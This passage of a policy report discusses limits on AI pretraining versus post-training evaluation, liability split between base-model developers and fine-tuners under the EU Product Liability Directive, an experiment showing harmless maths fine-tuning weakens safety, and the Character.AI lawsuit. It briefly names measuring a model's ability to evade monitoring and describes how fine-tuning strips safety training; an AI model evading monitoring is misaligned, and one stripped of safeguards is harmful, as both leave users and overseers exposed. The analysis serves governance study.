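Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, all taken after all training is complete. This would catch more than a limit on pretraining, but only once the model exists. Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, think existing base models may be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour Pachocki's proposal because an incomplete limit would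 provide some time and developers could extend it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when it ended.

### When one organisation trains the base and another fine-tunes it

Companies' descriptions of training can make safety sound like the responsibility of whoever does the post-training. In a document explaining its technology, OpenAI warns that a base model could produce inappropriate content and credits post-training with making it "safer, more accurate, and aligned with user needs". But once a developer releases a model's weights, others can undo this work. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that, before releasing weights, a developer should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including by fine-tuning. That position would make the original developer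 responsible for anticipating later training that it does not control.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product the modification did not affect. The original manufacturer has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product.

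Those defences suit a car with new brakes better than a neural network, because full fine-tuning can change every weight and may leave no part of the model unaffected. Even low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights, changes what the layers compute.

Maini and colleagues' experiment shows how hard such a case could be. The models all seemed safe after instruction tuning, but fine-tuning on school maths then weakened their safety by very different amounts, depending on their pretraining text. If a tutoring company had done the maths training, it could truthfully say that it had added nothing harmful, and the base developer could truthfully say that its model was safe on release. The legal question would be whether a base model is already defective if harmless training can so easily remove its safety. Under the directive, both companies can be liable for the same damage, so a court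 need not find a single correct split between the stages before compensating the victim.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a boy who had died by suicide sued Google and Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim against Google to proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the app and had taken a substantial part in integrating its models. The judge decided only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no trial to determine how much of the chatbot's behaviour came from the underlying model and how much from what Character Technologies did with it.
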